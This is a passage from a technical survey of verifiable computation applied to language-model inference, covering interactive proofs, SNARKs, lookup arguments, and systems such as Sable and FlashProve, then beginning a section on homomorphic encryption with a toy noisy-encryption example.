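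4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer. The last claim concerns the extension of the input, which the verifier evaluates itself.

A provider that sends a wrong output must also make a false claim about every later layer, unless it gets lucky with a random choice. The verifier checks the last claim against the input and rejects it if it is false, without ever seeing the values in between. The amount of data exchanged grows with the number of layers and with a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size, so the protocol suits wide, shallow computations. It requires no cryptographic assumptions and is sound even against a provider with unlimited computing power.

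The verifier also has to evaluate the wiring polynomials, which is quick if the wiring follows a regular pattern. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can compute the values it needs before it knows the input, but this takes at least as long as reading the whole circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that reusing these values destroys soundness.

### Thaler's protocol for matrix products

A straightforward GKR provider would do work proportional to the cube of the circuit's size. Later researchers reduced this to the size times its logarithm. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) removed the logarithm for circuits with regular wiring. For the product of two 512 × 512 matrices, whose circuit has about 268 million gates, Thaler's provider took 38 seconds and the verifier took a tenth of a second. Evaluating the circuit without a proof took 6 seconds.

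Thaler then found a much cheaper method for matrix products that avoids the circuit altogether. If D = AB, the extensions of the three matrices satisfy

D̃(r₁, r₂) = Σ Ã(r₁, k)·B̃(k, r₂)

where k runs over the labels of A's columns. The verifier picks r₁ and r₂ at random, evaluates D̃ there, and checks the value with a single run of sumcheck. The provider can multiply the matrices by any method it likes, and the proof adds only on the order of n² operations. For n = 2,048, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds with ordinary integers, and the proof added 0.13 seconds, an overhead of 1.007. The verifier took 2.89 seconds.

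For a single matrix product, Freivalds' algorithm is simpler and requires no extra work from the provider. Thaler's protocol is better for chains of products. It reduces a claim about a product to claims about single values of Ã and B̃. If A is the result of an earlier product, the next run of sumcheck can check the claim about Ã, so the provider never has to send A. Thaler gives the example of finding the longest of all the shortest paths in a network of a million points. The proof takes kilobytes, while sending a single intermediate matrix would take terabytes.

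### Probabilistically checkable proofs

In another line of research, the verifier reads only a few symbols of a long written proof. The central result is the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2023) describe in *State of the Art Report*. Any proof that a computer can check quickly can be encoded so that a verifier needs to read only a constant number of randomly chosen positions. The verifier always accepts the correct encoding of a valid proof. If the statement is false, it rejects with a fixed probability, whatever string it is given. Repeating the test brings that probability as close to 1 as needed.

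The string is too long to send. If it stays with the provider, the provider can wait to hear which positions the verifier wants and then make up symbols that fit together. Joe Kilian solved this problem in 1992 with a hash tree. The provider builds the tree over the string and sends the root. The verifier then names its positions, and the provider returns those symbols with the neighboring hashes that connect them to the root. For a string of a billion symbols, returning 100 symbols with their hashes takes about 96 kilobytes.

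Kilian's protocol is sound only against providers with limited computing power, because a provider with unlimited power could find two strings with the same root. Cryptographers call such a protocol an argument and reserve the word "proof" for protocols that are sound against any provider, such as GKR.

In 1994 Silvio Micali removed the interaction. The provider computes the verifier's random choices itself by hashing the root, so it doesn't know the positions until it has fixed the string. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the answers. Replacing random questions with hashes is called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. It also works for sumcheck and GKR, because the verifier in those protocols sends only random numbers. Each hash has to cover all earlier messages as well as x and y, or the provider could choose its claim after learning the questions.

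A dishonest provider can try many strings until the hash selects favorable positions. If it can try 2⁸⁰ strings and each has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of passing, about 2⁴⁰ will pass. The chance per attempt must therefore be far smaller than in an interactive protocol, for example 1 in 2¹²⁸. Micali's security proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an idealized box that returns a fresh random value for every new input. Engineers use standard hash functions instead, although according to Goldwasser and colleagues, later results make it highly questionable that any actual function can replace a random oracle in general.

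### What a SNARK is

A SNARK is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check, and "non-interactive" means that the provider sends it in a single message. "Argument" means that the proof is sound only against providers with limited computing power.

"Of knowledge" concerns the witness, the data that the provider uses in the proof but doesn't send. For a commercial language model, the witness consists of the weights and all the intermediate values. Suppose that the provider has published a hash of its weights. A SNARK then proves that the provider actually has weights that match the hash and turn the prompt x into the answer y. A proof that such weights merely exist would be almost worthless, because an enormous number of inputs match a 256-bit hash, and some of them may well produce any given y. In the formal definition, an efficient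 procedure could extract a valid witness from any provider that reliably produces acceptable proofs.

The verifier probably has to settle for an argument here. ZKProof cites strong evidence that an interactive proof that is sound against providers with unlimited computing power can't, in general, be much shorter than the witness. If the witness is a model's 35 gigabytes of secret weights, such a proof would be too long to be useful.

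A SNARK doesn't have to hide the witness. Zero knowledge, which means that a proof reveals nothing except that its statement is true, is a separate property. People often confuse the two, a mistake described in a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)*. Most "ZK-rollups", which process blockchain transactions in bulk, use proofs that are succinct but not zero-knowledge.

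### Pinocchio

SNARKs became nearly practical with *Pinocchio*, a system that Parno, Gentry, Howell and Raykova presented in 2013. It compiles programs in a subset of C into arithmetic circuits and uses a single divisibility test to prove that every multiplication gate is correct.

Take a circuit that computes 3 × 4 = 12 and then (1 + 1) × 12 = 24. We assign the number 1 to the first multiplication and 2 to the second. Let v(x), w(x) and y(x) be polynomials that give the left input, right input and output of each gate at its number:

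- v(x) = 4 − x, which is 3 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2
- w(x) = 8x − 4, which is 4 and then 12
- y(x) = 12x, which is 12 and then 24

Both gates are correct exactly when v(x)w(x) − y(x) is zero at 1 and 2, which means that t(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) divides it. Here the difference equals −8·t(x). If the provider claimed 25 instead of 24, y(x) would become 13x − 1 and the difference would be −1 at x = 2, so t(x) would not divide it. With a million multiplications, t(x) has a million factors, but one divisibility test still covers all of them.

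The provider has to show that some polynomial h(x) satisfies v(x)w(x) − y(x) = h(x)t(x). Whoever sets up the system picks a secret number s and publishes values of the form Gᵏ, where each k is computed from s. G belongs to a group in which nobody can feasibly recover k from Gᵏ. The provider combines the published values to get v(s), w(s), y(s) and h(s) in this hidden form. An operation called a pairing lets the verifier multiply two hidden numbers once, which is enough to test the equation at s. Further values in the proof show that the provider used the same wire values in v, w and y.

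The secret s has to be destroyed. Someone who knew it could choose false wire values, divide the number v(s)w(s) − y(s) by t(s), and present the result as h(s), although no polynomial h exists.

The provider can easily make the proof zero knowledge by adding random multiples of t(x) to v(x), w(x) and y(x). This hides the wire values, and t(x) still divides the result. For one program, adding zero knowledge took 300 milliseconds, 0.1 percent of the time needed to make the proof.

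A Pinocchio proof is 288 bytes, whatever the computation. Checking it took about 10 milliseconds on a laptop, plus 0.4 to 15 microseconds for each number in the input and output. Checking proofs from earlier general-purpose systems took 100,000 to 10 million times as long. For three of the seven test programs, checking the proof took less time than running the program in C. Programs with many comparisons did worse, because they translate into large circuits.

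Making the proof took far longer. If 300 milliseconds is 0.1 percent of the proving time, the whole proof took about five minutes. The program evaluated a polynomial with at most 644,170 coefficients, which an ordinary computer does in milliseconds. *Pinocchio* cites an estimate that cloud computing costs a small business about a sixtieth of what its own machines do. By the break-even rule, with L/p = 60, outsourcing is then worthwhile only if the overhead is below roughly 60. But the provider's cryptographic operations took about a thousand times as long as ordinary modular arithmetic, and their number grew in proportion to the size of the circuit. In a comparison of systems on matrix multiplication, only Thaler's special-purpose protocol was practical for the provider.

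### Why practice chose proofs over garbled circuits

In 2010, three years before Pinocchio, Gennaro, Gentry and Parno presented the construction described at the start, in which the provider evaluates a garbled circuit under homomorphic encryption. Unlike Pinocchio, it hides the input from the provider, and it relies on more standard assumptions. Its main disadvantage is the amount of computation it requires. A garbled circuit works on single bits, so multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more than a thousand gates, and the provider must perform each gate's decryption under homomorphic encryption. Pinocchio uses arithmetic circuits, in which the same multiplication is one gate, and the provider runs the computation normally before making the proof.

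The other differences also favor proofs for commercial inference. In the garbled-circuit scheme, the client has to know the function to prepare the keys, so the provider can't keep its weights secret. With a SNARK, the provider can use secret weights, anyone can check the answer, and the rejection problem doesn't arise. However, the client has to show the provider its input.

The stronger assumptions behind SNARKs are hard to avoid. Security proofs for Pinocchio assume that a provider can produce certain pairs of group elements only by combining published ones in a known way. Nobody can test such a knowledge assumption by running an attack and seeing whether it succeeds. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs found in 2011 that, for statements with a secret witness, the security of a succinct non-interactive argument can't be proved by standard techniques from an assumption that can be tested this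 way. If there is no secret witness, weaker assumptions are enough. *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* (Kalai, 2018) surveys work that led to protocols with one message in each direction for any polynomial-time computation.

### Polynomial commitments and the setup

Most newer SNARKs combine a protocol like sumcheck with a polynomial commitment. The provider sends a short value that fixes a polynomial f. Later it can prove that f(r) = u for any r the verifier chooses, without sending f. At the end of sumcheck, the verifier needs the value of an extension at a random point. If the extension encodes secret weights, the verifier can't compute this value itself, but the provider can send it and use the commitment to prove it is correct.

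One type of polynomial commitment uses the same hidden numbers as Pinocchio. The polynomial f(X) − u is divisible by X − r exactly when f(r) = u. To prove that f(r) = u, the provider therefore computes the quotient q(X) and sends q(s) in hidden form. The verifier uses a pairing to test whether q(s)(s − r) = f(s) − u. The opening is a single group element of a few dozen bytes.

This again requires a trusted setup, in which someone creates s and must then destroy it. Several parties can share the task so that s stays secret if at least one of them deletes its part. Pinocchio requires a new setup for every circuit, and so for every change to a model's architecture, whereas the commitment requires only one setup for all polynomials up to a given size.

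A transparent setup involves no secret. For example, the provider can use a hash tree to commit to the values of f at many points. It must then show that these values come from a polynomial of low degree. A method called FRI does this by repeatedly halving the number of coefficients. The provider splits f into its even and odd powers, f(X) = e(X²) + X·o(X²). The verifier sends a random α, and the provider commits to e(Y) + α·o(Y), which has half as many coefficients. After 20 rounds, a polynomial with a million coefficients has shrunk to a constant. The verifier checks at a few random positions that each set of values follows from the one before. To prove that f(r) = u, the provider applies FRI to the quotient (f(X) − u)/(X − r). The proofs are much larger than Pinocchio's, typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes, but they rely only on hash functions, and no known quantum algorithm breaks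 them.

Bulletproofs, another transparent method, have short proofs that take long to check, which limited them to small circuits. According to Alpen Labs, a blockchain company, researchers later remedied this with folding schemes, in which the provider merges the claims about many steps of a computation into one claim and proves only that.

The commitments also help make sumcheck zero-knowledge. Without this change, its messages would reveal sums of secret values. Before the protocol starts, the provider commits to a random polynomial ρ and states its sum. The verifier then picks a random number c, and they run sumcheck on g + cρ, so that ρ masks every message. The commitments must also hide the polynomials.

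In *Sum-check Is All You Need*, Thaler (2025) writes that a SNARK provider spends most of its time committing to data and proving that the data is well formed. He argues that the fastest systems use sumcheck to reduce the time spent on both, because it lets the provider commit to less data.

### Lookups for nonlinear steps

To compute ReLU, a circuit has to test whether a number is negative, and no single gate modulo p can do that. Pinocchio solves this by splitting the number into its bits. The circuit checks that each bit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which holds only for 0 and 1, and that the bits, weighted by powers of two, add up to the number. A ReLU on a 16-bit number therefore takes about 17 multiplications instead of one comparison, and exponentials take even more multiplications.

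A lookup argument replaces this circuit with a table. For ReLU on 8-bit numbers, the table has 256 rows, each with an input and the correct output. The provider then proves that every input–output pair in its computation appears somewhere in the table. A random number γ turns each pair into a single number, input + γ·output. Let c₁, c₂, … be the numbers from the computation and t₁, t₂, … those from the table, and let mⱼ be how often the computation uses row j. The provider commits to the pairs and the counts, the verifier picks a random α, and they check that

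Σ 1/(α − cᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

If some cᵢ is missing from the table, the two sides are different functions of α. With N lookups and T rows, they agree at fewer than N + T values of α, so a random α exposes the error with near certainty when p is large. Both sides are long sums, which sumcheck can handle. The work per lookup no longer depends on how complicated the function is, but the table must be small enough, which is one reason quantized models are easier to prove.

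### What a proof establishes

Suppose a provider has published a commitment C to its weights. A valid SNARK for an answer y to an input x then shows that, except with negligible probability, the provider knows weights w that match C and make the circuit F output y when given x and w.

The assumptions behind this statement depend on the system:

| System | Sound against | Relies on | Who can check |
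|---|---|---|---|
| GKR | any provider | the verifier's random choices | the verifier who asks the questions |
| Kilian | providers with limited computing power | a hash function without findable collisions | the verifier who asks the questions |
| Micali | providers with limited computing power | a hash function that behaves like a random oracle | anyone |
| Pinocchio | providers with limited computing power | knowledge assumptions and the destruction of s | anyone |
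| Garbled circuits (2010) | providers with limited computing power | secure garbling and homomorphic encryption, with rejections kept secret | the client with the secret key |

Soundness doesn't guarantee that F is the right program. Woodcock and colleagues assign that question to program verification. Someone has to translate the model into a circuit, and a mistake there can be worse than an ordinary bug because the provider can exploit it. If the circuit for ReLU omits the check b(1 − b) = 0, which forces each bit b to be 0 or 1, a provider can split the number 5 into the "bits" 5, 0 and 0. It can then choose values that give a wrong output and produce a proof that every verifier accepts, even though the cryptography works correctly.

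## Proofs of language-model inference

A SNARK can prove a language model's inference once the model is written as a circuit, but the first such proofs took thousands of times as long as the inference itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares published performance figures. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 graphics chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At half its top speed, the same chip would run that pass without a proof in about a third of a second, so the proof took roughly 2,400 times as long. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor to prove a pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) makes a separate proof for each layer.

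A language model produces one new token per pass, so proving every pass separately would mean proving the early part of the text repeatedly. DeepProve avoids this by proving a whole reply at once. According to Xia and colleagues, it proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, and a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds to check. Both models are very small. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, DeepProve would prove less than one token per minute for a model with 32 billion weights on the same processors.

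Solberg, who developed Sable, identifies three obstacles to proving inference for larger models. The model has to be converted into an exact function of integers, those integers must not wrap around the proof system's prime modulus, and the record of the computation doesn't fit in memory.

### An exact integer model

Floating-point results depend on the chip and the batch size, so Sable replaces the model with an integer version. The provider must also serve this version to customers, because a reply from the floating-point model would fail the proof at the first token where the two models' outputs differ.

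Sable rounds the weights to whole numbers from −127 to 127. The weights in each column share one power-of-two scale, as do the entries in each token's vector. The sum of products is then an exact whole number, and the provider rescales and rounds it once at the end. Exponentials, reciprocals and activation functions come from tables. If a table entry falls very close to a rounding boundary, Sable recomputes it to 60 digits, so that every machine gets the same table.

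### Numbers that wrap around the prime

zkLLM and zkGPT used primes of about 256 bits, large enough for any number that occurs in a model. Sable uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, about 2.1 billion, because chips multiply numbers of this size much faster. But a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, which leaves little room below p.

Because the proof uses arithmetic modulo p, a range check can accept a wrong result. Suppose p = 101 and the provider has to divide 30 by 8 and round to the nearest whole number, which gives 4. To prove that a result c is correct, the provider shows that 30 + 4 − 8c lies between 0 and 7 modulo 101. For c = 4, this gives 2. But c = 16 gives −94, which is 7 modulo 101, so it would pass too. The proof therefore also has to show that c is at most 15. Solberg worked out such limits for every step of the model. One is needed because 130,050 × 2¹⁴ exceeds the p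 used in the actual proof by exactly 32,767. Without that limit, a provider could have rescaled a vector wrongly whenever a certain sum of squares came to 130,050.

Lookups can wrap around too. If a provider uses a value a exactly p times and a isn't in the table, its terms 1/(α − a) add up to p/(α − a), which is 0 modulo p, so the false value has no effect on the check. A proof for 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰ and checks each group separately.

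The verifier draws its random points from a larger number system built on p, with about 2¹²⁴ elements, because a provider that can try billions of times could too easily guess a random number modulo p.

### A record too large to store

For a text of 16,384 tokens, the provider must commit to about 600 billion numbers, which take up several terabytes. Sable stores only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. It computes each layer's record, commits to it and discards it, then recomputes it from the stored vectors whenever the proof needs it.

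Sable builds each layer's record three times. For 4,096 tokens, one build takes about 42 milliseconds, so all the builds for 64 layers take about 8 seconds. This rebuilding lets the proof fit on a single graphics chip, with peak memory use of 37 gigabytes for 4,096 tokens and 72 gigabytes for 16,384.

### One layer, from weights to proof

Solberg's main example is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 64 layers. Once per model, the provider converts the weights to whole numbers, encodes them with an error-correcting code and commits to the result with a hash tree. Since the model is open, anyone can repeat these steps and check that the hash tree has the same root.

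Once the provider has generated the reply, it runs the prompt and the reply through the model together in a single pass, which is what it proves. Each layer involves these steps:

1. The provider divides each token's vector of 5,120 numbers by the smallest power of two that brings them all between −127 and 127. Lookups show that it rounded correctly and that no smaller power would have worked.
2. It multiplies the vectors by the query, key and value matrices. Sumcheck reduces a claim about the results to claims about one value of the vectors' extension and one value of the weights' extension. The provider proves the value for the weights by opening the commitment.
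3. It computes each token's scores with itself and all earlier tokens, and names the position with the highest score, M. For every score s, it looks up M − s in a table of exponentials. The table has no rows for negative numbers, so a provider that named the wrong position would find no row for the true maximum.
4. The table returns whole numbers up to 1,024. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, in suitable units, it returns 1,024, 377 and 139. These add up to 1,540, which gives softmax shares of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, correct to three decimal places.
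5. The provider uses the shares to average the values, with a table of reciprocals in place of division. It multiplies the average by another weight matrix and adds the result to the vector that entered the layer.
6. The feed-forward step uses the same methods, with another table for the activation function.

As in GKR, the proof runs backward, from the tokens of the reply to the prompt.

After the last layer, the model has a score for each of about 152,000 tokens. At temperature zero, the provider uses lookups to prove that no token has a higher score than the chosen one. At higher temperatures, a table turns the scores into whole-number weights, and the provider uses a random number to choose a token according to those weights. If three tokens have weights of 4,096, 1,507 and 554 and the rest have zero, the provider needs a random number from 0 to 6,156. It picks the first token if the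 number is below 4,096, the second if it is between 4,096 and 5,602, and the third otherwise.

The provider must not be able to choose the random numbers used to generate a reply. The client therefore sends a random value, which is hashed with the prompt, the settings and the weight commitment to determine all of these numbers. A provider could still refuse requests until it received a value it liked, so the client should count refusals.

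The proof also covers the stopping rule. Otherwise the provider could cut a valid reply short and the shortened reply would still count as valid. The client has to know the entire text that the model read, including any instructions the provider added. Many commercial providers keep these instructions secret.

### What Sable achieves

In November 2026, Sable proved Qwen2.5-32B's computation of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own inference program took to compute the same tokens. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though its chip is several years newer than zkLLM's.

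At public rental prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents. By the break-even rule, it is worth buying only if the client would otherwise lose more than that on average. If one reply in twenty came from the wrong model, each wrong reply would have to cost the client more than $1.28 to justify the proof. The proof does not prevent leaks, which made up the whole expected loss in the earlier break-even table.

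Clients who can run the model can check its output faster without a proof. The integer version always gives the same result, so an auditor with the weights and a similar chip can rerun the 4,096 tokens in about two seconds and require an exact match. A Sable proof is useful to people without such a chip, who must download 134.8 MiB and spend 19 seconds checking it on one processor core.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a random sample of the encoded weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a client could solve for all of them. If customers of a service with a million replies a day pooled their proofs, they could do so in less than half an hour. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for open models. The planned remedy is a second proof, zero-knowledge and much shorter, showing that the verifier would accept the first. Proving the verifier's hash computations would add only about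 6 percent to the proving time, but the zero-knowledge part doesn't exist yet.

Rounding to whole numbers also changes the model. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original ranked the same next token highest at only 86.3 percent of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. A reply of 500 tokens will therefore almost certainly differ from the original model's, though it needn't be worse. The integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and GSM8K. The proof doesn't measure this loss, because it covers only the integer version.

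### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights and handles a much larger model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released the code in November. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model with 400 billion weights from the earlier comparison, which is unrelated to the Maverick protocol. The proving time depends on the weights the model uses for each token, which number only about 17 billion. FlashProve reads the weights from ordinary memory one layer at a time, so it can run on a single H100 with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

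FlashProve processes 111 tokens per second with a batch of 24 requests, but only 17 with a single request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The batch takes about 221 to 226 seconds. A single request that fills the 1,024-token window, the most FlashProve accepts, takes about a minute. At $3 an hour for the chip, a full window in a batch of 24 costs about 0.8 cents.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at about 72 across test runs and 94 at the heaviest load, relative to vLLM, a widely used inference program, running on eight H100s. This comparison is more demanding than Sable's because vLLM is highly optimized and was timed reading a finished text, which is much faster than generating one. A proof is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one. The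 client also downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once.

To keep the weights secret, the provider can use each commitment for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. It then needs a new one, which takes 39 minutes to make.

The figure of 110 tokens per second counts all the tokens in the window, but the default proof checks only one, as Solberg points out. It shows which token the model ranks highest given the text in the window, without checking how that text was produced. A provider could write a long reply with a cheap model, have the large model add the last token and obtain a valid proof. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the default proof covers all of it. Proving each token of a 500-token reply this way would require 500 proofs, which would take up to 77 minutes of chip time and cost nearly $4.

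An optional setting in FlashProve checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but the test is looser than requiring each token to have the highest score. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes. It also uses an integer model, whose top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

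The team proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the protocol's proofs. A bug in that program can't make a correct verifier accept a false result, but it could leak the weights.

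Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to detect attackers who tamper with a model's output, and to verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

### FlashProve-Next

Sable and FlashProve both require an integer model. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that a provider who serves the ordinary floating-point model but proves an integer one will sometimes fail to produce a proof. Each failure reveals something about values that should stay hidden. Song leaves the served model unchanged and proves a weaker statement. Song is an independent researcher, and the work is connected to Anthropic's FlashProve only by name.

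While the model runs, the provider records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation, such as a matrix product, and later commits to them. A hash selects random blocks and tokens. The proof shows that each selected block's output matches the correct result for its recorded input to within rounding error, and that each selected token follows the sampling rule. Rounding errors can't build up from one block to the next, because every check starts from a recorded input. The scheme is meant to keep the weights, the hidden instructions and any hidden reasoning secret.

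By default, the proof guarantees only that less than half of the computation, measured by the work it takes, and less than half of the tokens are wrong. It checks 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of a group is wrong, all 105 samples miss the errors with probability 1/2¹⁰⁵, so a provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has about one chance in 2⁴¹ of passing. Swapping the whole model is easy to catch because it makes nearly every block wrong, but the guarantee does not rule out replacing 49 percent of the tokens in every reply. Lowering the limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

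Song also excludes some larger savings. A provider could set the vectors of the early part of a text to zero from some layer on. The later computation would be consistent with the zeros, so Song estimates that the provider could avoid about 70 percent of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4 percent of the computation counted as wrong. With texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a provider could skip up to 55 percent of the work by ignoring tokens that receive little attention, because leaving them out changes the result by no more than a rounding error. A stricter check lowers this to 37 percent.

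In almost four million checks on five models, the rounding test never rejected honest work. The proofs are less developed. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of chip time at a weaker setting that allows about one false acceptance in a million. It is not yet known whether this compact form of the proof is zero-knowledge.

### The systems compared

| System | What one proof covers | Model tested | Proving cost | Proof size | Checking time |
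|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | about 2,400 times inference (estimate) | under 0.2 MB | — |
| DeepProve | a whole reply | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 0.7–0.9 s per token | — | 1–3.7 s |
| Sable | a whole reply, with sampling and stopping rule | Qwen2.5-32B | 41–50 times inference | 141 MB | 19 s |
| FlashProve | by default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 72–94 times inference | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
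| FlashProve-Next | random samples from a whole reply | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s per proof | 8.4 MB | 0.01 s |

None of these systems yet proves the computation and sampling of every token in a long reply from a large model while keeping the weights secret. Sable comes closest in what it proves, and FlashProve comes closest in secrecy and model size.

The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens per second for a single request to Gemma 4 31B on one H100, compared with about 44 for Sable and 17 for FlashProve. FlashProve reaches about 110 in batches of 24. Attestable's proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that Attestable labels these results alpha, limits texts to 16,000 tokens for now and rounds the matrix products to whole numbers.

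### Where the proving time goes

Sumcheck lets a provider prove matrix products with little extra computation, so most of the overhead comes from the rest of the proof. For 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B performs about 530 trillion multiplications by weights. Sable makes only one lookup for roughly every 740 of these multiplications, but proving still takes more than 40 times as long as inference. Nearly half of the lookups come from softmax. Each layer has 40 attention heads, and each head needs a lookup for every pair of tokens, for a total of 344 billion over 64 layers. The provider must also encode and hash all the intermediate values it commits to.

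Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the slowest step depends on the proof system and the length of the text. When they proved steps of fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model to new data, opening the commitments to the fixed weights took nearly the same time for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on intermediate values grew with the length. The weights therefore take up a larger share of the proving time for short requests, which is one reason to prove many requests together. Provers can also run out of memory. One configuration with 13 billion weights didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte chip but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

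AI chips are poorly suited to generating proofs. They get most of their speed from units that multiply matrices of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Proofs need arithmetic modulo primes of 31 to 256 bits, which mostly runs on the chip's slower general-purpose units. A chip with fast modular multiplication would help, but once one operation is faster, another limits the overall speed. If commitments take half of the proving time, making them ten times as fast makes proving only 1.8 times as fast overall.

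Many published accelerators speed up the elliptic-curve operations that systems such as zkLLM use for commitments. They would do little to speed up Sable or FlashProve, which use hashes and error-correcting codes instead. Only three of the twenty accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed had been tested on machine learning, all with image-recognition networks.

Solberg's measurements suggest that proofs for short and long texts would benefit from different improvements. A sumcheck round can't begin until the previous one has been hashed, and a proof involves about a million such hashes. Moving the hashing from the main processor to the graphics chip cut the hashing time from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds per round. In an earlier version, recording the chip's instructions for one layer and replaying them for the others cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds. For 16,384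 tokens, this saved only 1 percent because the chip was already busy. The largest rounds at that length already use 83 to 88 percent of the available memory bandwidth, so speeding them up would require faster memory. Proofs for short texts would gain more from shorter delays between rounds.

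## Computing on data the provider cannot read

Even if a provider proves that it computed every token of its reply correctly, it has still read the whole prompt. One-time masks can hide the prompt, but the client then has to compute the nonlinear steps itself and exchange hundreds of messages with the provider per token. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the client sends the encrypted prompt once, and the provider runs the model on it without decrypting it. With multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute together on pieces of the data, each of which reveals nothing on its own.

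### Encrypting with noise

A toy scheme shows how a provider can compute on encrypted numbers. All arithmetic is modulo one million, so only the last six digits count. The client's secret key is s = 321. To encrypt a small number m, the client picks a random a and a small random error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where

b = 100m + e − a·s

To decrypt, it computes b + a·s, which equals 100m + e, and rounds to the nearest hundred.

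| Message | a | b | b + a·s | Decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, with error 2 | 487,215 | 604,287 | 302 | 3 |
| 5, with error 3 | 130,862 | 993,801 | 503 | 5 |
| Sum of the two pairs | 618,077 | 598,088 | 805 | 8 |

The provider gets the last pair by adding the first two, which doesn't require s. This also adds their errors, 2 and 3, to give 5. If the client had encrypted 17 numbers with an error of 3 each, their sum would be off by 51, and the client would round it to the wrong hundred.

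Without the errors, a provider that guessed a few messages could solve for s. Even with them, the toy key is easy to find by trying all million values. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, but a, b and s are polynomials with 65,536 coefficients. For transformers, the modulus is typically more than 1,600 bits long. Security depends on the ring learning with errors assumption, which is that no feasible computation can tell such pairs (a, b) from random ones. Maverick's masks rely on a related assumption.

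### Multiplication and bootstrapping

To multiply two encrypted numbers, the provider multiplies out their decryption formulas:

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s²

The provider can compute b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ without knowing s. The client fills in s and gets 302 × 503 = 151,906. The scale is now 100 × 100, so this represents about 15.19 instead of 15. The inputs were off by only 0.02 and 0.03. Adding them would give an error of 0.05, while multiplying them gives an error of about 0.19, so multiplication increases the noise much faster than addition does.

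The ciphertext now has three parts. The provider turns it back into a pair using an encryption of s², which the client supplies in advance. It then divides both the ciphertext and the modulus by 100 to restore the original scale, which leaves about 1,519 modulo 10,000. The division rounds a, and this rounding error is multiplied by s, so a key of 321 could spoil the result. Real keys therefore use only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1.

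In the toy scheme, the modulus is now too small for another multiplication. Multiplying 1,519 by 302 gives more than 450,000, which doesn't fit below 10,000. Real schemes start with a modulus that is a product of many primes and drop about one prime per multiplication, but a deep model needs more multiplications than any reasonable number of primes allows.

Cryptographers had wondered since 1978 whether a provider could compute on encrypted data without limit. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way, which he called bootstrapping. It relies on the fact that decryption is a computation, so the provider can run it on encrypted data. The client gives the provider an encryption of the secret key s. When the noise in a ciphertext (a, b) is almost too large for correct decryption, the provider runs the decryption formula on it with the encrypted s in place of s, which produces a new encryption of the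 same message. The rounding step removes the old noise, leaving only the noise that bootstrapping adds. This works if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption and still tolerate the noise from at least one more operation. It also requires the assumption that an encryption of the key under itself reveals nothing.

### CKKS and its slots

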